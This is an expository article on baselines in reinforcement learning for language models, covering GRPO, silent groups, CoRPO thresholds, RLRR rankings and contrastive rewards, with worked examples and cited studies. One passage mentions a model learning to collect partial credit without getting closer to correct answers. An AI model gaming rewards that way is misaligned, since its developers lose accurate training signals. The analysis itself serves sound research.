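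Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the policy gives the right one 20 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and a single parameter, θ, sets the log odds of the right answer. The factor ∇ log π is then +0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. The table shows the change in θ for a step size of 1.

| Baseline | Change after a right answer | Change after a wrong answer | Average change | Variance |
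|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 (average reward) | +0.64 | +0.04 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 | +0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 5 | −3.20 | +1.00 | 0.16 | 2.822 |

The average change is the same for every baseline, even the absurd 5, but the noise varies enormously. With a baseline of 0, the policy learns only from right answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from wrong ones. A baseline of 0.8 produces less noise than the average reward does. It removes the noise completely, but only because this example has two answers and one parameter.

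Replacing a pass mark with a reference agent's score on the same prompt therefore changes how steadily the model learns, but not what it learns on average, even if the reference agent performs poorly.

Averages can be misleading, though, because each update changes which answers the policy draws next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, questioned the usual view that baselines help only by reducing noise. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, then proved that noise reduction can't explain why baselines help one algorithm, natural policy gradient. The variance of its updates is unbounded with or without a baseline, yet whether the algorithm succeeds depends on the baseline.

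When rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, the algorithm can settle permanently on an inferior answer. If the policy samples such an answer several times in a row, each sample makes that answer much more likely, and soon the policy almost never samples any other. Subtracting the policy's expected reward makes the updates less aggressive. As the policy concentrates on one answer, its expected reward approaches that answer's reward, so that answer's advantage shrinks and the other answers remain possible. The policy then reaches the best answer with probability 1.

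Training may take a long time. In one simulation with 20 possible answers and noisy rewards, the policy began with an 88 percent chance of giving the second-best answer and needed about eight million updates to move away from it. The proof also assumes that the algorithm uses the policy's exact expected reward, which nobody knows for a language model. An average over eight attempts may steady the updates in a similar way, but the proof doesn't cover it.

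### When the baseline does change what the model learns

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the answer being scored, because b can no longer be moved outside the sum. Suppose a developer scores each answer with one reward model and subtracts a second reward model's score for the same answer. If the two models' scores always match, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, however good or bad its answers are.

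The average of a group of attempts includes the answer being scored, so strictly it breaks the rule too. The average of the other attempts follows the rule, because they are independent of the scored answer once the prompt is given. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with G attempts, subtracting the average of all G gives exactly (G − 1)/G of the advantage that subtracting the average of the others would give. Including the scored answer therefore only makes the updates smaller, by 12.5 percent with eight attempts, and a larger step size can make up the difference.

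Dividing the advantages by the spread of scores in the group makes the updates larger on some prompts than on others, which changes how training balances progress across prompts.

Clipping can also make the baseline matter when an algorithm makes several updates from one batch of answers. The baseline determines whether an answer's advantage is positive or negative, and clipping limits increases in probability if it is positive and decreases if it is negative. Clipping has no effect if the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*.

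The result also fails if the reward depends only on whether an answer beats the reference. Suppose a steady style of answer always scores 6, while a riskier style scores 10 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. The steady style has the higher average reward whatever fixed reference score is subtracted. If only beating the reference is rewarded, the steady style still does better against a reference score of 5, which it always beats, but the risky style does better against a reference score of 8, which the steady style never beats.

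### How GRPO works

The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It works as follows for each prompt.

1. The policy writes G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
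4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation to get the advantages.
5. It updates the policy, using each answer's advantage for every token in that answer. A clip limits the change, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model.

GRPO needs no critic, because the group's average replaces the second network's prediction of the reward.

Giving every step of an answer the same advantage is crude, because a wrong answer can contain correct steps. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another language model to check the individual steps in answers to 500 mathematics problems. In the answers with a wrong final result, 51.5 percent of the steps were correct, and GRPO would still penalise them. But this problem comes from grading only the final result, so scoring against a fixed pass mark would cause it too.

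For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick found a simple formula for the whole update on a prompt. If k of the G answers are right, then, leaving aside the clip and the drift penalty,

update = σ · (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the right answers, s₋ is its average over the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Each right answer has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Averaging over the group therefore multiplies s₊ − s₋ by k(G − k)/(G²σ), which equals σ²/σ, or σ. This factor is the strength of the update, and without the division in step 4 it would be σ². The table gives the values for eight attempts.

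| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Strength of update | Strength without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Verma warns that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups that split 7 to 1, so that prompts the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong count for too much. The table supports only part of this. The one answer that differs from the other seven does get an advantage of magnitude 2.65. But the division only narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups, and the update as a whole is still weaker for a 7 to 1 split than for an even one.

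Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores changes the goal of training. In very large groups, subtracting the average alone raises the mean success rate p across prompts. Dividing as well raises the mean of 2 arcsin √p, which gives more than twice as much weight to an extra percentage point of success at 5 or 95 percent as at 50 percent. Bay and Yearick applied this to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates for one model. Dividing raised the share of total update strength on problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, however, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

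Extra weight on hard problems may be useful. In that simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. Unlike in a real model, progress on one problem could not help or hurt another, because each had its own parameter. Developers who want the highest average success rate can use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. It also corrects a flaw in the original loss, which averages over the tokens of each answer and so penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer.

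### How often groups are silent

Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its answers receive the same score. With a success rate of p, and if the attempts are independent, the probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

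The figures for success rates of 90 and 99 percent are the same as for 10 and 1 percent.

Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight attempts would be silent on Big-Math, as would 17 percent of groups of 64. In a training run on mathematics problems with eight attempts each, Yu and colleagues found that 59 percent of steps had silent groups. The share rose from 54 to 62 percent between the early and late parts of training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85 percent during training.

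The success rate depends on the prompt as well as the model's ability. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered only 0.08 percent of school mathematics questions correctly under one prompt format, often because it produced the answer tags without an answer. At that rate, 99.4 percent of groups of eight attempts would be entirely wrong. A different format raised the success rate to 18.3 percent, and 80 percent of groups then had the mix of correct and incorrect answers needed for training. It therefore makes sense to try other prompt formats before changing the algorithm.

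### What an all-wrong group costs

Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times and gives dangerous help every time, and the grader correctly scores all eight answers 0. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average, which is also 0. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the scores do nothing to discourage the dangerous answers. The advantages would also be 0 if the model had refused safely all eight times and received the same score for each refusal.

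When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful requests, half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe (*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, 2026). Other parts of the algorithm still act on such groups. The drift penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point, and some versions of GRPO include a bonus for varied answers. They show that if every answer the model can reach is unsafe, the bonus spreads probability more evenly over unsafe answers. In their trial, the model's responses to difficult harmful requests became more varied but remained mostly unsafe.

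Ordinary GRPO still reduced the average error on four safety tests for three of the four models, but the smallest model's average error rose from 22.6 to 24.9 percent. Most of the models evidently learned something from the mixed groups, but not on the requests where they most needed to improve.

A pass mark of 0.5 would have given each of the eight unsafe answers an advantage of −0.5 and made all of them less likely. This is a benefit of the fixed standard, but a limited one. With only two possible answers, whatever probability the wrong one loses goes to the right one. But a request for dangerous help has countless possible answers, and the lost probability may go to another unsafe one, because the eight attempts include no safe answer to reinforce.

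Even when every answer in a group is right, the model may still have something to learn, as an experiment by Latif and colleagues suggests. They trained a reasoning model with a safety instruction in the prompt, then removed the instruction for testing. The model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts, and even 1,000 prompts only lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4 to 15.2 percent. Their explanation is that the instruction led the model to give eight equally good answers to many prompts, so those groups provided no training signal even though the model was still unsafe without the instruction. They did not measure how many groups were affected, so this remains a conjecture.

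### The bias in the groups that remain

Excluding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong makes the remaining averages unrepresentative. If a model's success rate on a prompt is 1 percent, any mixed group of eight still has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 12.5 percent. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that in mixed groups the average overstates the policy's true success rate on prompts it usually fails and understates it on prompts it usually gets right. As a result, right answers to hard prompts receive too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts receive too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the standard deviation is calculated from the same selected groups.

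This is consistent with the baseline proof. An example is a prompt with a 10 percent success rate, scored in groups of eight attempts without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Advantage over the true success rate | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in groups where every answer is wrong. Over all groups, the average credit for right answers and the average penalty for wrong ones are both exactly seven eighths of their true values. This shrinkage is harmless and comes from including each answer in the average it is compared with. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to mixed groups.

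Discarding groups whose attempts all score the same also doesn't tilt training towards easy or hard prompts, at least before any division or clipping. For a hard prompt, the average update from mixed groups is larger than the average from all groups, but fewer groups are mixed, and the two effects cancel. Yang and colleagues' remedy gives hard prompts more weight and easy ones less, and it improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains could come more from the extra practice on hard prompts than from correcting an error.

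### Discarding silent groups

DAPO, a method from 2025, discards groups of answers that all receive the same score and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Every update then uses a full batch of useful answers, but generating the discarded ones still takes computation. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, compared DAPO with choosing prompts at random when training a model on 250 mathematics problems. DAPO generated about 138 answers per step to obtain 64 useful ones, and average accuracy on a separate test was 60.5 percent, against 54.5 percent for random choice. Random choice generated only 64 answers per step, so part of DAPO's gain may come from the extra computation.

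Developers can avoid some of the waste by predicting which prompts will produce mixed groups. Sha and colleagues based their predictions on the success rates of a smaller model that attempted every problem first. Combining this with DAPO cut the number of generated answers by 10.6 percent, or about 875 per run, at the same average accuracy. The preparation took 4,000 answers from the smaller model, so it makes most sense if the developer can reuse them. In a separate comparison with a fixed number of answers, the same preparation more than halved the early silent groups but left final accuracy about the same.

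Discarding also does nothing to improve the model on a prompt it always fails. If that prompt is a harmful request, the algorithm discards the attempts that show the behaviour the developer wants to correct.

### Sampling more answers

More attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1 percent, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one right answer, and 299 give a 95 percent chance. The badly prompted model succeeds 0.08 percent of the time, so it needs about 870 attempts for an even chance. Bay and Yearick also calculate that GRPO needs groups of 11 attempts at a success rate of 50 percent, and 69 at 5 percent, for its average update to reach 95 percent of its large-group strength. Using one group size for every prompt therefore gives the hard ones too few attempts.

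Computing time rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* that doubling the number of attempts lengthened the training of a nine-billion-parameter model from 93 to 173 hours on 64 processors. About 11 percent of the Big-Math problems were either always or never solved in 64 attempts, so a larger group of attempts might still provide no training signal for many of them.

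### Adding a known correct answer

If the developer already has a correct answer, training can use it even when all the model's attempts fail. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose which of two descriptions better matched a person's emotions in a video. When all four attempts were wrong, it added the right choice to the group. The right choice got an advantage of u and each wrong choice got −u, where u is 1 minus the model's probability for the right choice. If that probability were 10 percent, u would be 0.9, a strong correction. In the full system, this raised the average score from 85.6 to 88.2 percent on pairs where one description contained a deliberate error.

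That task suits the method unusually well, because the correct answer is a single choice between two options. A stronger model may write a long solution that the learner would almost never produce. The update formula assumes that the learner sampled the answer itself, so the baseline proof no longer applies when the answer comes from the stronger model. Lee and colleagues warn that treating such an answer as the learner's own makes its policy drift. Chen and colleagues instead add a separate training objective that makes the model imitate a safe answer to each harmful request. Their complete method reduced the smallest model's average safety error to 1.7 percent, but it includes several other changes, so the safe answers may not account for the whole reduction.

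Lee and colleagues put the known answer in the prompt instead. They show the learner a correct solution from a larger model beside one of the learner's own wrong attempts, without saying which is which, and ask it to solve the problem. In another prompt, they list the learner's wrong answers and label them all as wrong. The learner then writes new answers, which the grader scores as usual, so training still uses only answers the learner wrote itself.

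Their most useful evidence concerns questions that a two-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts. Both training runs repeated hard questions. With the added prompts, the model later answered 28 percent of these questions correctly at least half the time without any help in the prompt, compared with 4 percent after repeated practice alone. Training took 79 hours instead of 69, a much smaller increase than from doubling the number of attempts.

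Other repairs score the failed answers differently, using a fixed threshold or a ranking. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, ranks wrong answers by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity when it answers correctly. These repairs don't need a written solution for every prompt, which matters because a program can often check answers to problems that nobody has solved yet.

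## Two opposite repairs: a correctness threshold and a full ranking

Graded scores can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, because wrong answers can earn different amounts of partial credit. Verma recommends such grades for hard problems, for example credit for correct steps in a mathematical solution. But the better wrong answers then score above the group's average, so GRPO gives them a positive advantage and makes them more likely.

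Researchers have proposed two seemingly opposite changes. One adds a fixed threshold that wrong answers cannot exceed. The other ignores the size of the scores and ranks all the answers in the group, including the wrong ones.

### The threshold

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, change only GRPO's baseline. Their method, correctness-relative policy optimization, uses

b = max(threshold, group average)

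The threshold is the lowest score that counts as correct. While the group's average is below the threshold, the baseline is the threshold itself, so no wrong answer can get a positive advantage. Once the average passes the threshold, the baseline is the average again, and a correct answer has to score above the average to get a positive advantage.

They tested the method on a model that checks other models' work. The checker receives a question with one right and one wrong solution and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on how far the right solution's rating exceeds the wrong one's.

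| Right solution's rating minus wrong one's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 |
| −4 or −3 | −2 |

The threshold is 0. In one example, the checker wrote that the right solution's binary search was flawed, rated it −1 and gave the wrong solution 1. The difference is −2, so the reward is −1. The group's average was −1.125, as it would be if seven of eight attempts scored −1 and one scored −2. The advantages are

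GRPO: −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125

CoRPO: −1 − 0 = −1

GRPO reinforces the mistaken judgment because it is slightly better than the average, while CoRPO penalises it. In a representative batch from early in a GRPO run, 18 percent of the attempts were failures that likewise had a positive advantage.

### What the checker learned

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on either coding or mathematics questions and tested it on both. The table shows mean percent accuracy over 16 samples per question.

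| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse in the domain it trained on and slightly better in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns more transferable reasoning, but these differences are very small. The mathematics test has 157 questions and the coding test has 196. If the two models' accuracy on a question typically differed by 20 percentage points in either direction, the average gap on 157 questions would have a standard error of 1.6 points, about as large as the gap they found. The coding-trained model's rate of solving a mathematics question at least once in 16 samples rose from 88.8 to 90.1 percent, a difference of about two questions.

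Other choices mattered much more. Replacing a rating scale from 0 to 10 with the four-value scale raised CoRPO's mean in-domain accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. The results suggest that the threshold improves transfer, but confirming this would require larger tests and repeated runs.

### How the threshold can matter at all

A baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change the average update. On a prompt where the group's average reward stays below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is a constant, so its average update should match GRPO's. The clip on probability changes cannot explain a difference either, because Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch.

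Suppose the checker can give three verdicts on a question, each with its own parameter. The verdict is a mild mistake (worth −1) 70 percent of the time, a confident mistake (worth −2) 20 percent of the time, and right (worth 0.5) the other 10 percent. The table shows how each parameter changes with a step size of 1, first after a group of seven mild mistakes and one confident mistake, then on average over all possible groups of eight.

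| Verdict | GRPO, this group | CoRPO, this group | GRPO, average | CoRPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild mistake | +0.109 | −0.088 | +0.031 | +0.035 |
| Confident mistake | −0.109 | −0.025 | −0.166 | −0.190 |
| Right | 0 | +0.113 | +0.136 | +0.155 |

After this one group, GRPO shifts probability to the mild mistake, and the chance of a right verdict falls from 10 to 9.4 percent. CoRPO shifts probability away from the mild mistake, which raises the chance of a right verdict to 11.8 percent even though the group did not contain one. It also slightly raises the chance of the confident mistake, from 20 to 20.6 percent.

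Over all groups, the updates differ only by a harmless factor of seven eighths, which comes from including each answer in its own average. Both methods make the mild mistake more likely, because its score of −1 is above the policy's average of −1.05. CoRPO never gives a failed attempt a positive advantage, but that failure can still become more likely over many updates, because the heavier penalties on worse failures shift probability towards it.

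Garg and colleagues discarded groups whose attempts all scored the same, which changes CoRPO's average. GRPO is unaffected because it gets no training signal from such groups. Under CoRPO, a group of eight mild mistakes would have made that mistake less likely. Without such groups, CoRPO's average change for the mild mistake rises from +0.035 to +0.052, so in this example it reinforces the mistake more than GRPO does. The filter also removes the training signal that a threshold could have provided when all attempts were equally wrong.

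The order of updates can matter too, because each update affects which answers the policy tries next. *Beyond variance reduction* isolated this effect by comparing a high and a low baseline that gave the same average update and equal noise. In a problem with three choices worth 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the low baseline settled on the second-best choice. All 15 runs with the high baseline reached the best one, though sometimes more slowly. A high baseline gives more samples a negative advantage, which pushes the policy to try something else.

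Garg and colleagues cite related theory from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* to argue that CoRPO prevents the policy from settling too early. But the proofs that a bad baseline can trap a policy are for natural policy gradient, which is more aggressive than the algorithm Garg and colleagues use. Simulations with ordinary policy gradient looked similar, so the explanation is plausible, but it does not predict how large the effect should be. CoRPO's high baseline also makes its updates noisier. In the example with three verdicts, the average squared advantage is 1.53 with a baseline of 0 and 0.42 with the policy's average score as the baseline.

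Experiments by other groups suggest that emphasising penalties can harm training. When *From Absolute to Relative* replaced GRPO's group average with a fixed baseline of 0.5 on right-or-wrong tasks, performance dropped significantly, and accuracy declined late in training. This is not quite a test of CoRPO, because CoRPO returns to the group average when the model does well. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained two models on 25,000 programming problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Models trained with methods that gave extra weight to failures learned quickly at first, but later their rewards fell and their answers became less varied. They also generalised worse to competition mathematics, the opposite of what Garg and colleagues found.

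Their explanation is that wrong answers fail in many unrelated ways, so the lessons specific to each failure largely cancel out and what remains pushes the model in a shared direction. CoRPO may avoid some of this because its extra penalties fade. The share of attempts it measured against the group's average rose from about 30 percent early in training to 80 percent later. Even so, Decugis and colleagues recommend emphasising failures late in training, whereas CoRPO does so early.

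All of this assumes that the answers come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy, shifting the baseline does change what the model learns. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to lower the baseline rather than raise it.

### Is a near miss progress?

Garg and colleagues limit their rule to tasks where correctness is objective but scores are poorly calibrated, meaning a higher score does not reliably indicate a better attempt. Their own task fits fairly well, because the difference between −1 and −2 shows how strongly the checker preferred the wrong solution, but a weaker preference does not mean its reasoning was better.

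A program that fails only one of ten tests may need just one more correction, so making such programs more likely could help the model reach a correct one. Verma's case for graded rewards relies on this, and a rule that no failure should ever gain probability would give up some of the benefit. But the model may also learn to collect partial credit without getting closer to the right answer, as in Verma's run where the reward held steady while accuracy fell.

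Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that near misses can slow learning even when their scores are accurate. A mediocre answer that the policy gives often may gain probability faster than an excellent one it rarely gives. In their simplified model, the policy can become so concentrated on the mediocre answer that it takes arbitrarily long to reach the best one. The delay grows as the best answer's initial probability shrinks. The near miss need not cause this delay if training on it also makes the best answer more likely. But the policy may never reach the best answer if that training makes it less likely.

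They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward. So a large initial gap is a useful warning that partial credit may fail, but it doesn't reliably predict which reward will work better.

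These results support changing the reward more than changing the baseline. Shang and colleagues' theory uses exact average updates, in which any baseline cancels out, so lowering the near miss's reward would free the policy from the trap, but a CoRPO-style constant would not. In the example with three verdicts, scoring the mild mistake −2 changes its average update from +0.035 to −0.175 and raises the right verdict's from +0.155 to +0.225. A developer who thinks near misses don't lead to correct answers should probably give them no partial credit. If they do, partial credit with an ordinary group average seems better.

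### Ranking the whole group

*From Absolute to Relative* calls its method reinforcement learning with relative rewards, or RLRR. It addresses two problems with scores. With right-or-wrong marks, the share of groups that teach anything fell below 40 percent late in training. Scores from a reward model avoid this, but they have no fixed scale. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, by minimising

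loss = log(1 + e^(−δ))

where δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss keeps falling as δ grows, so training always favours a wider gap. Adding the same number to every score makes no difference.

One extreme score can distort the advantages of a whole group. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 30, the average is 9, and the second-best answer gets a negative advantage. Replacing the scores with ranks scaled from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which puts the second-best answer above the average of 1/2.

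RLRR uses this even spacing when there is no way to check correctness. When a program can mark answers right or wrong, it adds a small bonus to the mark instead:

score = correctness + 0.1 · tanh(G / rank − 1)

Here G is the number of answers, and the best answer has rank 1. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.1. The ranking puts right answers above wrong ones and, among the right ones, favours shorter answers. A reward model determines the remaining order. The reward model built for this purpose ranks four answers together instead of scoring each one separately.

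A group of eight wrong answers now produces a training signal. Their bonuses range from 0.1 down to 0 and average 0.059, so their advantages initially range from +0.041 to −0.059. RLRR then caps a wrong answer's advantage at +0.001, so the worst four answers become less likely, but the best four are barely reinforced. In this last respect, on tasks with checkable answers, RLRR is much closer to CoRPO than the contrast between thresholds and rankings suggests.

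A matching limit caps the penalty on a right answer at 0.001. Without it, the worst answer in a group of eight right ones would be penalised for being long or inelegant. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that the same problem can arise whenever a reward combines correctness with other qualities.

### How much the ranking contributes

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for RLRR and GRPO on two models that had already learned to reason, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

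| Model and task | GRPO | RLRR with correctness bonus formula | RLRR with ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 53.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5 billion, logic puzzles | 12.5 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 62.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8 billion, logic puzzles | 54.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

These gains are larger than CoRPO's, especially on logic puzzles. But on the larger model, DAPO scored 63.3 percent on the puzzles just by replacing groups that gave no learning signal, so a ranking is not necessary for much of that improvement.

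A test with random rankings raises more doubt about the mechanism. It kept right answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each category, which removed all information about quality beyond correctness. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 percent, random ranking 37.5 and the trained ranking model 38.0, so random ranking achieved about 70 percent of the trained model's improvement over GRPO. One possible reason is the cap on advantages. When every answer in a group is wrong, even a random order penalises about half of them and hardly reinforces the rest, which is roughly what a threshold would do.

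The benefit also shrinks as groups grow. With eight attempts per prompt, RLRR averaged 55.3 percent on mathematics and GRPO 54.3, but with 16 attempts both averaged 55.4. This suggests that RLRR mainly makes better use of small groups. RLRR raised the share of useful groups from 48 to 100 percent and increased computing time for 100 training steps from 72.8 to 79.1 processor-hours, a much smaller increase than doubling the number of attempts would usually require.

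Rankings are more directly useful on writing tasks, where no program can check the answer. Converting two existing reward models' scores into ranks raised results on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. The purpose-built ranking model raised the result to 81.3. Most of that gain seems to come from a better judge, because converting scores to ranks added less than two points when the judge stayed the same.

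Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, found similar benefits with a simpler method. They give the best answer in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others spaced evenly between. They argue that a reward model trained on pairs of answers learns which answer is better, but not by how much. They trained models to write summaries and to chat, then had GPT-5 compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with GRPO. For their largest model, the ranking method won 52 to 61 percent of the comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 percent on chat, depending on the stage of training and how randomly the models sampled their answers.

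The ranking method also matched GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Both methods used the same learning rate, but in a group of eight the ranking method's average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the policy also drifts faster from its starting point. A fairer test of the ranking itself would give GRPO a correspondingly higher learning rate.

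Spacing the scores evenly can also exaggerate trivial differences. If eight summaries are almost equally good, one still gets −2, and the order may depend only on noise in the reward model.

### When each repair should work better

A threshold should help most when the grader reliably tells right answers from wrong ones but its scores for wrong answers are mostly noise. The model must also fail fairly often, because CoRPO is identical to GRPO once the group's average passes the threshold. Garg and colleagues advise choosing a threshold close to both the correctness cutoff and the model's average score on medium-difficulty prompts. A much higher threshold penalises nearly every attempt, so the model learns slowly. Developers who want the threshold to correct shared errors should also keep the groups in which every attempt fails with the same score.

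A ranking should work better for summaries, stories and conversations, where no score clearly separates success from failure, if the judge orders answers more reliably than it scores them. It can also help on checkable tasks when most groups provide no training signal and larger groups would take too much compute. However, the random-ranking result suggests that an ordering that takes little compute may provide much of the benefit.

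Ranking is most dangerous when every answer makes the same serious mistake, such as giving the wrong drug dose, and no separate check exists. RLRR's cap on wrong answers then cannot prevent the best-written answer from getting a positive advantage, because nothing has identified it as wrong.

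## Subtracting the starting model's score when the judge is unreliable

A ranking doesn't record whether any of the answers is acceptable, so it can put the best-written wrong answer first. The usual kind of reward model has the same problem, although its output looks like an absolute score, because it learns from pairs of answers that show which one people preferred but not whether that one was good.

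### A score with no zero

Most of these reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, it predicts that people prefer the first 73 percent of the time. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction, so they fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states formally that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Even with more comparisons, the fitted scores approach the true ones only up to an additive constant, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

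An answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another, and a score above zero doesn't mean an answer is acceptable. If both answers in a pair are bad, one is still preferred, and training raises its score relative to the other's.

The missing zero point does limited harm to the goal of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy. The zero point matters more when a developer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

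Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give scores a zero point by letting annotators reject every answer. Rejection counts as another option, with a score fixed at 0. An answer's score is then the log odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the answer is acceptable for that prompt.

They tested this with simulated annotators and a small model that continued film reviews, where "acceptable" meant positive in tone. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers raised average quality, but the reward model also approved more unacceptable answers. The number rose from 104 with one answer per prompt to 210 with 32, because the top score among many is often an overestimate. Raising the pass mark as the number of answers grew cut this to 63 and lowered average quality slightly. Giving the reward a meaningful zero is evidently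 not enough when a fallible reward model picks from many answers.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, took their zero from the starting model, the one that reinforcement learning is about to improve. Before training, the starting model writes up to five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, the learner's reward is

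contrastive reward = score of the learner's answer − average score of the starting model's answers

Subtracting the starting model's score removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt. The method takes little compute because the developer generates and scores the reference answers only once.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that earlier work had already subtracted the score of a reference answer, written by a person or by the starting model. They also show that, with one reference answer, the difference is the log odds that people would prefer the learner's answer to the reference, so a difference of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent chance that they would.

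Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with their contrastive method and with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic. GPT-4 compared the two resulting models' answers to about 100 harmlessness prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Human annotators decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order. The evaluators preferred the contrastive method in 32.4 percent of cases and ordinary PPO in 14.7 percent, with 52.9 percent ties, which matches 33 wins, 15 losses and 54 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance between one and two percent of the time.

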